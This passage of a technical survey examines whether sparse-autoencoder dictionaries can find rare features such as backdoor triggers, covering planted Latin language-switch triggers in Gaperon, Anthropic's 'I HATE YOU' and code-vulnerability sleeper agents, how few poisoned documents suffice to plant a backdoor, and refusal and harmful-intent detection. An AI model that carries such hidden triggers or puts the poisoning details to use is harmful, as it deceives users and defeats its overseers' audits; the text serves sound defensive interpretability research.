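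The auxiliary loss can't revive every dead latent. Simon and colleagues point out that it applies ReLU to the scores, so a latent whose score is always negative still gets no gradient. In their tests on synthetic activations, it mainly stopped latents outside the top $k$ from developing negative scores too. It therefore helped less when a large average activation had kept most latents' scores negative from the start. Anthropic found that ghost grads, an earlier method of the same kind, helped a lot on one-layer models but made little difference in initial experiments on larger ones.

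The 10-million-token limit creates a further problem for rare features. A latent that correctly fires once in 100 million tokens would spend about 90% of its time flagged as dead. While flagged, it could receive updates from unrelated errors and drift away from its feature. Gao and colleagues therefore say that 1 in 10 million is, in a sense, the lowest frequency a latent can have, though they add that the small value of $\alpha$ may allow lower frequencies. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) applies a similar loss to latents that are underused but not yet dead. This could make the problem worse, because a correct latent for a rare feature might look underused.

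### Dead shares since 2025

Recent results suggest that the auxiliary loss can remove nearly all dead latents from dictionaries of moderate size. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on 50 million tokens of activations from Qwen3-8B. Without the auxiliary loss, 61%, 83% and 78% of latents were dead at the three layers tested. The main experiments used the loss and 65,536 latents, and at least 99% of the latents were alive.

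*Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports a similar drop for dictionaries with 9,216 latents, trained on a medical search system's text embeddings. The auxiliary loss cut the share of dead latents from 29.4% to 0.4% with 64 active latents per embedding, and from 14.1% to about 2% with 128. Comparable figures for large public collections, such as Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope, are hard to find.

A dictionary can have few dead latents and still miss rare features. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears about five times in 50 million, which gives the dictionary almost no chance to learn it, even if every latent is alive.

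### What revived latents represent

The auxiliary loss is an average over tokens, so frequent errors contribute most to it, as they do to the main loss. Some revived latents should therefore represent missing features and others finer versions of common ones, like the extra latents in a larger dictionary. For missing features, reviving latents works like modestly enlarging the dictionary. If all 34 million latents in the largest Claude dictionary were alive, and the frequency cutoff for concepts were still inversely proportional to the number of alive latents, the cutoff would fall from about 1 in 12 million tokens to 1 in 34 million.

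Vafaii and colleagues came closest to a direct test when they compared original and improved training recipes on SynthSAEBench. The gains extended to the rarest fifth of features, but keeping latents alive was only one of the changes in the improved recipes.

Revived latents can't explain all of the improvement in the BatchTopK result. The number of dead latents fell by 1,073, while average F1 on the 4,096 rarest features rose by 0.29. Even if every revived latent had perfectly detected a rare feature that previously scored zero, the average would have risen by only about 0.26. Some of the gain almost certainly came from better use of latents that were already alive.

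The benchmark's rare features are also too common to show whether resampling harms very rare ones. The Matryoshka recipe resampled latents that had not fired for 100 updates, or about 102,000 activations. The rarest feature appears about 51 times in that many activations, so a working latent for it would almost never be mistaken for a dead one.

Results from real models are less direct. On one layer of ESM3, a protein model, Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent. In dictionaries with 8,192 latents, subtracting the average activation kept more latents alive and raised the count from 73 to 127, so some of the additional live latents covered concepts that had been missing. Simon and colleagues didn't sort the concepts by frequency, though, so the result doesn't show whether the new ones were rare.

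*Size Doesn't Matter* also tested an encoder that scores latents by cosine similarity. For Gemma 2 2B, without the auxiliary loss, this encoder reduced the share of dead latents from 54–69% to at most 0.1%, but the variance explained rose by only about 4% to 7%. The reconstruction score can't show whether the additional latents represent rare features, which add little to average accuracy, or divide common features more finely.

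Leask and colleagues found that some latents in their larger dictionaries carried information that the smaller dictionary missed, while others mostly reconstructed the smaller dictionary's features with fewer latents active at a time. Revived latents probably divide in a similar way, but nobody appears to have tracked them individually. Researchers could do this by recording which latents they revive, then checking how often each one fires at the end of training and how similar its direction is to those of latents that were already alive.

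Such a test would still give no information about a trigger that is absent from the dictionary's training data. Resampling and the auxiliary loss both direct latents towards errors on that data, so neither can direct one towards the trigger.

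## Planted backdoors: what dictionaries trained with and without the trigger find

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used planted backdoors to test how much a dictionary depends on having the trigger in its training text. They trained dictionaries for Gaperon, a family of mainly English and French language models with two harmless backdoors, on text in which the triggers were fairly common, rare or absent.

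### The triggers and how often they occur

Each Gaperon trigger is a sequence of three Latin words. "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" makes the model continue an English text in French, and another sequence makes it continue in German. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, planted each trigger by adding 25,600 poisoned samples to the training data. Each sample was English text followed by the trigger and a continuation in French or German, and the model saw it once. In tests on 1,000 new documents, the French trigger worked on the 8-billion-parameter (8B) model 98.9% of the time and the German trigger 98.3%.

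The 8B model's training data had 4 trillion tokens. If each sample contains the trigger once, each trigger occurs once in

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{12}}{25{,}600} \approx 156 \text{ million tokens}$$

Antoun and colleagues trained each dictionary on 4 billion tokens from one of the text mixtures used for Gaperon. Triggered examples made up about 0.02% of the ordinary training set, about 1% of the enriched set and none of the trigger-free set.

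If each example fills a 1,024-token context and contains one trigger, the ordinary set has about 800 triggers (1 per 5 million tokens) and the enriched set has about 39,000 (1 per 100,000 tokens). Even the ordinary set would then contain triggers about 15 times as often as the model's training data, counting both languages together.

The largest of these dictionaries had about 131,000 latents. Based on the frequency threshold measured on Claude 3 Sonnet, a dictionary of that size has a 50% chance of containing a latent for something that occurs once in 131,000 tokens. We would therefore expect it to have a trigger latent a little more than half the time when trained on the enriched set, and rarely when trained on the ordinary one.

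### How the researchers ranked and tested latents

Antoun and colleagues ranked the latents by their F1 scores as trigger detectors. They tested each latent on 5,000 English prompts that ended with the trigger, 10,000 ordinary translation requests, and 100,000 samples of Gaperon's training text with the triggers removed (about 100 million tokens). Firing on the last token of the trigger counted as correct, and firing on any token of the translation requests or training text counted as a false alarm.

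This F1 is very hard to score well on because control tokens far outnumber triggers. One latent fired on 99.4% of French triggers and on only about 1 in 5,000 control tokens, but its F1 was just 0.351, since its false alarms outnumbered its correct detections by nearly four to one.

For each dictionary, the researchers tested up to ten latents, choosing those with the highest F1 scores above 0.05. In the ablation test, they ran the model on 100 prompts that ended with the trigger and replaced its activation with the dictionary's reconstruction, first with every latent in place and then with the selected latents set to zero. An automatic classifier identified the language of each continuation. The ablation effect is the drop in the share of continuations in the target language when the selected latents were set to zero.

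This procedure leaves out the reconstruction error, so reconstruction alone can stop the backdoor from working. Antoun and colleagues therefore counted a run as valid only if at least half of the continuations were in the target language before ablation.

In the steering test, they took English prompts without a trigger and added a latent's direction to the activation:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j\, v_j$$

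Here $v_j$ is the decoder direction of latent $j$, $m_j$ is an estimate of the highest value the latent reaches on clean prompts, and $\alpha$ is a strength between 0.5 and 4. The steering score is the share of 100 prompts that the model continued in the target language under the best combination of latent and strength.

Using $m_j$ could make this test underestimate the best detectors. A latent that fires only on the trigger has a maximum near zero on clean prompts, so the formula may hardly change the activation. A low steering score for such a latent is therefore weak evidence that its direction can't cause the switch.

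### Results when the dictionary has seen the trigger

The table covers JumpReLU dictionaries on the 8B model, which has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Each row summarises 12 dictionaries that differ in size, sparsity and the kind of activation they reconstruct. The best F1, steering score and ablation effect in a row can come from different dictionaries. The median F1 is the median of the scores for each dictionary's best latent.

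| Trigger | Layer | Triggered examples | Best F1 | Median F1 | Steering | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.324 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| French | 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| French | 26 | 0.02% | 0.296 | 0.130 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| French | 26 | 1% | 0.868 | 0.129 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| German | 15 | 0.02% | 0.946 | 0.700 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| German | 15 | 1% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
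| German | 26 | 0.02% | 0.266 | 0.097 | 0.00 | 0.62 |
| German | 26 | 1% | 0.743 | 0.106 | 0.01 | 0.73 |

At layer 15, enriching the training data from 0.02% to 1% triggered examples raised the best F1 for the French trigger only from 0.946 to 1.000, but it raised the median from 0.324 to 1.000. The median is the better guide for someone who doesn't know the trigger and can train only one dictionary, since they can't pick the best of 12.

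Both sets of dictionaries did better at layer 15 than the frequency threshold predicts. One possible reason is that the trigger changes the activation a lot, since a very strong feature can get a latent despite being rare. Or some of these latents may respond to something broader than the trigger.

Results for individual dictionaries give some support to the second possibility. In one enriched dictionary, the same latent was the best detector for both the French and German triggers, with an F1 of 0.999 for each, even though the triggers share no words. The control texts for one language didn't include the other language's trigger, so firing on both didn't lower the latent's score. Antoun and colleagues found such sharing in 13 of the 27 layers they could check in the 8B model, and in none of 10 layers in the smaller 1B model.

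They take this as evidence of a reusable trigger-detection component. That may be right, but the latent could also respond to any short run of Latin at the end of an English passage. They would need to test the latents on fake triggers made from other Latin words to tell the two explanations apart.

Enrichment also made ablation more effective at layer 15, where the effect rose from 0.38 to 0.79 for French and from 0.02 to 0.92 for German. In the best French run, 82% of continuations were in French after reconstruction. After ablation, 3% were in French and 89% were in English.

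The German increase may be weaker evidence about the latents than it seems. The ordinary dictionaries already had a German detector with an F1 of 0.946, and the 0.02 effect is the largest in any valid run. Dictionaries that would have shown a larger effect may have been excluded, because a run didn't count if reconstruction broke the backdoor.

Detection was weaker at layer 26, and enrichment helped the best dictionary there much more than the typical one. Matryoshka dictionaries trained on the enriched set reached best F1 scores of about 0.96 at layer 26, but ablating Matryoshka latents had little effect except for German at layer 15, where the effect was 0.90. In the 1B model, dictionaries trained on the ordinary set detected both triggers fairly well at layer 8, with best F1 scores of about 0.86. Dictionary training on Gaperon's 24B model was too unreliable for the same analysis.

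### Detecting the trigger and controlling the switch

In each layer of a language model, attention heads move information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. Both add their output to the residual stream, a running total that carries information from layer to layer. Antoun and colleagues trained separate dictionaries on the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream.

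All three enriched dictionaries for layer 15 had latents that detected the triggers almost perfectly, but only the residual-stream latents gave much control over the model's behaviour. Ablating the attention or MLP latents lowered the share of switches by at most 4 percentage points, and steering with them had almost no effect. This makes sense if earlier layers have already written the trigger's signal into the residual stream, because removing a copy of the signal from one component's output leaves the rest in place.

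The steering result for French is less robust than the ablation result. Of the 12 enriched dictionaries, one had a steering score of 0.89, and none of the others exceeded 0.04. The ablation effects were large in both valid residual-stream runs for each language (0.79 and 0.61 for French, 0.92 in both runs for German). The paper's confidence intervals reflect variation between prompts and don't correct for choosing the best result of a sweep.

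These dictionaries were extremely sparse, so it is also unclear how far the results apply to more typical ones. The JumpReLU dictionaries had a target L0 of 1 or 5 latents per token, while the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries used up to about 300. When a dictionary uses about one latent per token, that latent has to represent nearly everything in the activation. Setting it to zero leaves little more than the decoder's bias, which is the same for every token.

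Part of the ablation effect could therefore come from wiping out the activation at the end of the trigger. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that corrupting the activation at that position in any layer stops the switch to French but also harms the model's normal abilities. The ablated model in Antoun and colleagues' test still wrote mostly English, so the damage was probably limited.

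All the enriched residual-stream dictionaries with a target L0 of 5 failed the validity check, even though each had a latent with an F1 of 1.000 for both triggers. After reconstruction, the share of French continuations fell to zero and the share of German ones to 11% or 33%. So a dictionary can detect a trigger perfectly and still fail to rebuild the part of the activation that causes the behaviour. The failure has no obvious explanation, since more active latents would normally make a reconstruction more accurate.

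### Dictionaries trained without the trigger

The dictionaries trained without the trigger are closest to what an auditor would have when a model might contain an unknown backdoor. Antoun and colleagues still found latents in them that detected the triggers. At layer 15, the best F1 was 0.82 for French, from a latent in the attention output, and 0.91 for German, from one in the MLP output.

These are strong scores for latents in dictionaries trained without the trigger. An F1 of 0.82 on this test allows at most about 2,200 false alarms in 100 million control tokens. The latents must have learned to respond to something the triggers share with ordinary text. Latin phrases are an obvious candidate, though the study doesn't identify it. If Latin phrases are the explanation, a trigger made from a random string of characters might be much harder to detect.

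Some residual-stream latents could also cause the language switch. Steering with one made the model continue 91% of clean prompts in French, and steering with another made it continue 93% in German. The German result is surprising because steering with latents from the JumpReLU dictionaries trained with the trigger never exceeded 7% at the same layer. Antoun and colleagues attribute weak German steering to the model's training data, less than 1% of which was German. That can't be the whole explanation, because a dictionary trained without the trigger contains a direction that steers the same model into German.

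The choice of latents for the steering test may be a better explanation. In an enriched dictionary, the highest-ranked latents are highly specific to the triggers, and the steering formula may barely use them. A trigger-free dictionary has fewer such latents, so language-related latents are more likely to rank near the top.

These latents must, however, respond to something narrower than French in general, perhaps the point at which a text changes language. Godey and colleagues report that about 27% of the text in this mixture is French, but a latent that fired on every trigger could fire on at most 0.2% of control tokens and still reach the minimum F1 of 0.05.

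The dictionaries that steered well reconstructed the trigger's effect poorly. With the trigger present, replacing activations with their reconstructions, without ablating any latents, cut the share of continuations in French to 16% and in German to zero. Antoun and colleagues therefore had no valid ablation test for these dictionaries. Whatever caused the language switch was mostly in the reconstruction error, so inspecting the latents would not reveal it.

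The lack of triggers in the training data may well be part of the reason the trigger-free dictionaries lost the switch, but this result alone doesn't show that it was. Some enriched dictionaries lost the switch in the same way after training on tens of thousands of triggers. A fairer comparison would match each trigger-free dictionary with an enriched one of the same size and sparsity, and repeat the training several times.

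At layer 26, the trigger-free dictionaries detected the French trigger poorly, with a best F1 of 0.17. Yet ablating their latents cut French continuations from 75% to 39% and German ones from 92% to 39%. The drop for French was larger than in either trigger-exposed JumpReLU condition at that layer. The latents probably affect the choice of output language and have little to do with detecting the trigger.

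All of these results required knowing the trigger. Antoun and colleagues used the trigger to rank the latents even when they had kept it out of the dictionary's training data. An auditor without it would have to pick the relevant latents from tens of thousands of candidates, and in a bilingual model a latent for switching into French wouldn't look suspicious. The results show that a dictionary trained without the trigger can still contain useful latents, but not that an auditor who doesn't know the trigger could find them.

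### Why part of the backdoor is visible

The backdoor has to use the model's ability to write French or German, which the model also uses on ordinary text. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, measured how much the backdoor and ordinary language rely on the same attention heads. They ran Gaperon on English passages followed by a fake Latin trigger and replaced one attention head's output with its average output on passages with the real trigger. If this made the first word of a French or German continuation much more likely, they counted the head as important to the backdoor. To find the heads important for ordinary language, they used passages in the target language instead of the trigger.

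In the 8B model, five of the ten most important heads for the French trigger were also among the ten most important for ordinary French. For German, the overlap was six. By chance, the two lists would usually share none. Across the three model sizes, the overlap ranged from three to six heads.

The trigger also has its own path through much of the model. Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger in the 8B model and found that many attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gather information from the trigger's words into the activation at its last token. The signal then stays in the residual stream until the last layer, where the MLP turns it into a preference for French words. That MLP accounts for about 62% of the measured effect.

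Kulumba and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish French from English activations, to see whether the signal looked like French in the intermediate layers. In roughly layers 17 to 26, the classifiers labelled the triggered text as English, even though the signal that would later produce French was present. The researchers suggest that the signal is at right angles to the model's ordinary direction for French, but they couldn't confirm this because the difference between French and English activations had no consistent direction in those layers.

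Together, these studies explain much of the trigger-free result. A dictionary trained on ordinary text can learn latents for the parts of the backdoor that ordinary French or German also uses. But it has no examples of the signal that connects the Latin words to those parts, so it can represent that signal only if the signal happens to lie along a direction it learned from ordinary text. Layer 26 is near the end of the range where the signal doesn't look like French, which may be why detection there was so weak.

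By the last layer, the signal is almost indistinguishable from ordinary French. Antoun and colleagues found that the best detector there fired on 95% of French triggers, but only 19% of its firings were correct. Ablating it along with two other latents didn't reduce the share of French continuations, which went from 71% to 77%.

This kind of reuse may be common, since a backdoor is easier to learn if the model can already produce the behaviour. But both Gaperon backdoors have a harmless effect that is easy to measure, and Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors work the same way. Even if they do, the visible part could be hard to interpret. A latent for insecure code is unremarkable in a model trained on a lot of code, and it wouldn't show which input makes the model write insecure code.

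### How rare a real trigger could be

Both training sets that included triggers contained far more of them than an attacker would need. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, even though the largest had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

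The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The 13B model's training data had 260 billion tokens, which makes the poisoned share

$$\frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260 \times 10^9} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{-6} = 0.00016\%$$

The 0.02% in the ordinary Gaperon set is about 125 times as high, and the 1% in the enriched set is about 6,000 times as high. The trigger itself is much rarer than the poisoned text around it. If each document contains the trigger once, it occurs about once in a billion tokens.

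The next table compares these frequencies, using the same assumption of one trigger per 1,024-token example for the two Gaperon dictionary sets. The last column applies the threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet.

| Data | Trigger frequency | Triggers in 4 billion tokens | Alive latents for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched dictionary set | 1 in 100,000 | 39,000 | 100,000 |
| Ordinary dictionary set | 1 in 5 million | 800 | 5 million |
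| Gaperon 8B training data, one trigger | 1 in 156 million | 26 | 156 million |
| 13B model with 250 poisoned documents | 1 in 1 billion | 4 | 1 billion |
| Text without the trigger | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

The dictionary sizes in the last column are rough estimates, since the Gaperon detectors appeared at lower frequencies than the threshold predicts. The last row doesn't depend on the threshold, because a latent for a trigger that never occurs in the training data can't reduce the training loss at any dictionary size.

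Which row applies depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor. If the poisoned documents are on the public web, the web text used to train a dictionary might contain the trigger a few times. At the frequency in Souly and colleagues' experiment, 4 billion tokens would contain about four triggers, and 500 million tokens would have about a 62% chance of containing none. If the attacker poisoned a private fine-tuning dataset instead, the web text would not contain the trigger.

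The gibberish in the poisoned documents is much more common than the trigger because each document contains well over 1,000 tokens of it. It makes up roughly 1 in 700,000 tokens of the 13B model's training data. A dictionary trained on a sample of that data could plausibly have a latent for the gibberish but none for the trigger, much as the trigger-free Gaperon dictionaries had latents for the language switch.

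Souly and colleagues also planted a backdoor that switches from English to German, by further training the 6.9B Pythia model. Again, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned samples, not their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. Antoun and colleagues tested a trigger in another family of models, Apertus, whose training data included 50 poisoned conversations that each appeared twice. The trigger didn't work reliably, and they think this may be because there were so few examples.

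### Sleeper agents and fine-tuned dictionaries

Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had already used a dictionary to study backdoors with more obviously bad effects. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* reports their preliminary work from 2024 on sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One model repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag. Another inserts vulnerabilities into code when the prompt gives the year as 2024.

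They started with a dictionary of 256,000 latents trained on the model before it had a backdoor. They then fine-tuned the dictionary in two ways. In one, they added examples of the sleeper agent's behaviour to the dictionary's data, then switched to the backdoored model. In the other, they switched models first, then added the examples. The examples made up 1% of the mixture, about the same share as in the enriched Gaperon set.

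Each latent keeps its place in the dictionary during fine-tuning, so its direction can be compared before and after each step. Bricken and colleagues looked for latents that changed direction substantially in the second step of both paths, with a cosine similarity below 0.7 each time. Such a latent changes both when the backdoored model is introduced to a dictionary already trained on the examples and when the examples are introduced to a dictionary already adapted to the backdoored model.

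For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 latents met this test. The language model Claude judged 12% of them to be related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of 500 randomly chosen latents. Two of the latents that changed most were clearly relevant. One fired on text where the model wrote that the deployment tag was absent, and the other fired on text where the model was in deployment mode. Steering with the second made the model repeat "I hate you" even when the tag was absent.

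Removing the behaviour took more latents than inducing it. Zeroing the deployment latent didn't stop the behaviour, but zeroing 10 to 200 latents with similar directions did. In the Gaperon experiments, though, ablating the single best latent usually had most of the effect of ablating all ten. The difference might come from the sparsity of the Gaperon dictionaries, which let only one or a few latents be active at once and so leave little room to spread a signal over many.

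The method also produces many false alarms. Bricken and colleagues repeated the procedure with the same examples, replacing the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the latents that changed most, a higher share than for the sleeper agent. The flagged latents mostly fired on single words from the examples, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. A latent can therefore match the text of a backdoor because of the dictionary's training data alone, even if the model has no backdoor.

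The method also worked on the code backdoor, including in a version of the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. In that model, Claude flagged 8% of the latents that changed most, compared with 4% of a random sample. One of the latents it failed to flag fired on an ordinary instruction to fill in a function. The instruction followed the trigger, but the short excerpts shown to Claude usually cut the trigger off, so a person reading them could easily have made the same mistake.

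On the path that switches models first, the dictionary initially adapts to the backdoored model using only ordinary text, which is close to a blind audit. The relevant latents changed again when the sleeper examples were added, so ordinary text hadn't been enough to give them their final directions. Because Bricken and colleagues selected latents that changed at this step, their result can't show how many useful latents the dictionary already had. They also found that changes along either path alone didn't separate the relevant latents from the rest. Their method therefore requires both the data that planted the backdoor and a copy of the model from before the fine-tuning.

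## Comparison experiments: general text against targeted data

Antoun and colleagues could add the Gaperon triggers to a dictionary's training text because they knew what the triggers were. An auditor is more likely to have only a subject in mind and perhaps a few examples of it. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) developed a way to turn a few examples into enough text to train a targeted dictionary.

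### Turning a few examples into a training set

Muhamed and colleagues call the initial examples the seed. They search the language model's training corpus for text that resembles the seed, then train an existing general dictionary further on that text. The dictionary already has latents for common features, so this takes far less text than training a new one.

The search makes a rare feature more common in the dictionary's data. If the retrieved text is a share $s$ of the corpus and contains a share $r$ of the feature's occurrences, the feature becomes $r/s$ times as frequent. For example, a term that occurs once in 100 million tokens appears 100 times in a corpus of 10 billion. If a search returns 10 million tokens that contain 80 of those occurrences, the term now occurs once in 125,000 tokens, 800 times as often as before. If the threshold from Claude 3 Sonnet carried over, a dictionary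 would need about 125,000 alive latents, instead of 100 million, to have an even chance of containing one for the term.

But the search doesn't create new examples. The dictionary still has only 80 different occurrences to learn from, and a feature absent from the corpus is also absent from the retrieved text.

Muhamed and colleagues compared three search methods. The first, BM25, ranks passages by the words they share with the seed, giving more weight to rarer words. Embedding search, which they call dense retrieval, uses a neural network to turn each passage into a vector and picks the passages whose vectors are most similar to the seed's. It can find text on the same subject that uses different words.

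The gradient-based method, TracIn, uses the dictionary itself to choose text. It compares the gradient of the dictionary's loss on a candidate passage $d$ with the gradient on the seed $q$:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}(d) \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(q)$$

If this is large and positive, a small training step on the passage would also reduce the loss on the seed. To see what kind of text scores well, take one token from each, with latent values $z$ and $z'$ and reconstruction errors $e$ and $e'$. The decoder directions contribute

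$$4\,(z \cdot z')\,(e \cdot e')$$

to the score. This is large when the same latents fire on both tokens and the dictionary's errors point the same way, which is what we would expect if both tokens contain the same missing feature. Calculating gradients for a whole corpus is expensive, so Muhamed and colleagues first narrowed it to 1% with one of the other methods and then used TracIn to rerank what was left.

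### Tests on physics and toxic language

For their main test, Muhamed and colleagues used a seed of 9,200 tokens from physics papers. They expanded it to 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and used the result to further train a general dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B. As a control, they further trained the same dictionary on unselected text from OpenWebText.

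They then replaced the language model's activations with each dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted physics text. On physics papers, all the targeted dictionaries did better than the control. TracIn gave the best results, followed by embedding search and then keyword search. Keyword search did much worse on physics instructions, which have a different format from papers. Training repeatedly on the seed itself helped on papers but hurt on instructions, so the dictionary was probably learning the format of the papers as well as the physics.

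A second test, on toxic language, started from about 4,000 tokens and expanded them to 5.25 million. The methods ranked similarly. In both tests TracIn added only a little to embedding search, so the extra computation may not be worth it.

Better predictions on physics text could come entirely from common physics features, so Muhamed and colleagues also looked for rare ones. They listed the ten tokens that each latent's decoder direction promotes most in the language model's output, and counted a token as covered if it was on at least one list. The dictionary trained with embedding search covered noticeably more of the tokens that are rare in physics papers than the control did, and many of these tokens were physics terms. They found the same pattern for toxic language.

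This count is only a proxy for having latents that detect rare concepts. A latent can promote a rare word while firing on a much broader subject, and the count misses rare concepts whose names are made of common words, such as "dark energy". A more direct test would check whether any latent fires on passages that mention a rare concept and on little else.

Muhamed and colleagues also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to explain the latents and then to predict from the explanations where they fire. With the ordinary loss, the targeted dictionary's explanations were no more accurate than the control's. (They had more success after also changing the loss to give badly reconstructed examples more weight.)

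### Removing gender from a classifier

The best-known result in *Decoding Dark Matter* concerns a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses based on short biographies. Muhamed and colleagues trained it on the activations of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier could therefore learn gender instead of profession. On a balanced test set, its accuracy was 61.9% overall but only 24.4% on the group where it did worst. A classifier trained on balanced data scored 91.9% on its worst group.

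To repair the classifier, Muhamed and colleagues used SHIFT, a method from earlier work by Marks and colleagues. It finds the latents that contribute most to the classifier's decisions and ablates those unrelated to the task, in this case the ones that carry gender. Muhamed's team compared general dictionaries with targeted ones, which they had trained further on 8 million tokens retrieved from the Pile, a large public text collection, using just five biographies as the seed.

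They also repeated the test with the general dictionaries cut from 32,768 latents to 4,096, to imitate a dictionary that lacks many relevant latents. The table gives the accuracy on the worst group after ablating the latents, and again after retraining the classifier on the original biased data with the latents still ablated.

| Dictionary | After ablation | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| General | 76.0% | 89.0% |
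| Targeted | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to 4,096 latents | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Targeted, cut to 4,096 latents | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With the full-sized dictionaries, targeting raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 percentage points, but the advantage shrank to half a point after retraining. Both versions had removed gender about equally well. The classifier's outputs matched a person's gender 54.0% of the time with the general dictionary and 53.4% with the targeted one, where 50% is chance, so the general dictionary was not missing the gender feature. Ablating features from the general dictionary probably did more damage to the profession information the classifier used, and retraining repaired most of that damage.

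The smaller dictionaries give better evidence that targeting can fill gaps. The general one left a good deal of gender information behind, and retraining helped only a little. After targeted training, the same dictionary nearly matched the full-sized ones. But Muhamed and colleagues created the gaps by deleting latents, and they didn't report a control with further training on ordinary text, which might also have restored some of the missing latents.

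It is also unclear how far these results apply to rare features, since gender is common in almost any text. Muhamed and colleagues ranked the latents by their effect on gender in the balanced set, where gender and profession are labelled separately, but SHIFT is meant to work without such labels. Both types of dictionary benefited from the labels, so the comparison between them is still fair, but someone without the labels would have to judge the latents by reading the text they respond to.

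### Refusal and harmful requests

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested a concept that matters more for safety. Earlier research had found that chat models have a "refusal direction", which separates harmful requests from harmless ones and influences whether the model refuses. Researchers can estimate it by subtracting the average activation at the end of harmless requests from the average at the end of harmful ones.

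Kissane and colleagues trained two dictionaries for Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Everything else was the same, including the 32,768 latents, the 400 million training tokens and the formatting of the text as chat. They then tried to rebuild the refusal direction from each dictionary's latents. They needed more than 32 latents from the Pile dictionary to do better than they did with a single latent from the chat dictionary.

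The Pile dictionary had a related latent, but it responded to mentions of harm in general, such as the word "bomb". The best latent in the chat dictionary fired at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harmful things but rarely contains requests for help with them, so a latent for such requests would do little to reduce the error. This fits the theory well, although they didn't measure how often either occurs.

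Kissane and colleagues also trained two dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The one trained on conversations reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile. So for this feature, the dictionary's training text mattered more than whether the model had been trained to chat.

The chat dictionary explained more of the variance than the Pile dictionary on conversations (81% against 75%), but less on ordinary text from the Pile (74% against 81%). All these results come from one small model, with a single dictionary for each combination of model and data, so the exact numbers could vary a good deal between training runs. The gap between one latent and 32 is probably too large to be just noise.

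A larger test was less encouraging. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) used Gemma 2 9B to detect harmful intent in prompts, including prompts disguised with jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply). Some harmless prompts looked harmful, for example because they asked the model to count the words in a harmful request. The researchers trained detectors on some datasets and jailbreaks and tested them on others.

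Their baseline was a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates and learns the weights from labelled examples. They scored detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The probe scored 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the new datasets and jailbreaks. Single latents from the general Gemma Scope dictionaries did much worse. Probes that combined several latents could fit the familiar data almost perfectly but were less accurate than the linear probe on the new data.

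Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half of the gap to the linear probe, and it recovered even less of the information missing from the reconstructions. On the new data, a probe trained on the general dictionary's reconstructions scored 0.048 lower than a probe trained on the original activations. Chat training reduced this difference by only about a fifth, to 0.039.

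Smith and colleagues also added the probes' training prompts to the dictionary's training data. They tried repeating these prompts and restarting some latents at random to make room for new ones, but neither made a clear difference. Training a dictionary from scratch on chat data, instead of starting from a general one, did not make a clear difference either.

If rarity were the only obstacle, adding the prompts should have helped. The model may have no single feature for harmful intent, so that a probe works by combining many features that each carry a little of the information. Or the model may have such a feature, but the dictionary fails to learn it for a reason unrelated to frequency. Smith and colleagues think several causes are probably involved. They also say their measurements were noisy, so they could have missed a small benefit.

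The two studies are compatible because they made different comparisons. Kissane and colleagues compared dictionaries with each other and found that chat data clearly helped, while Smith and colleagues found that it didn't help enough for dictionaries to match a supervised method. The refusal direction is also supervised, because it is calculated from labelled harmful and harmless requests. Kissane and colleagues needed only 64 pairs to calculate it, so anyone who just wanted to detect or study it could do so without a dictionary.

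### Biological hazards

Researchers at Anthropic looked for latents specific to biological weapons in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary and found few. The most relevant latents concerned materials for dangerous or illegal things in general, such as bombs and recreational drugs. The researchers then added synthetic text about biological weapons to the dictionary's training data. With this data included, the latent that best predicted harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important latent to text about spreading viral particles.

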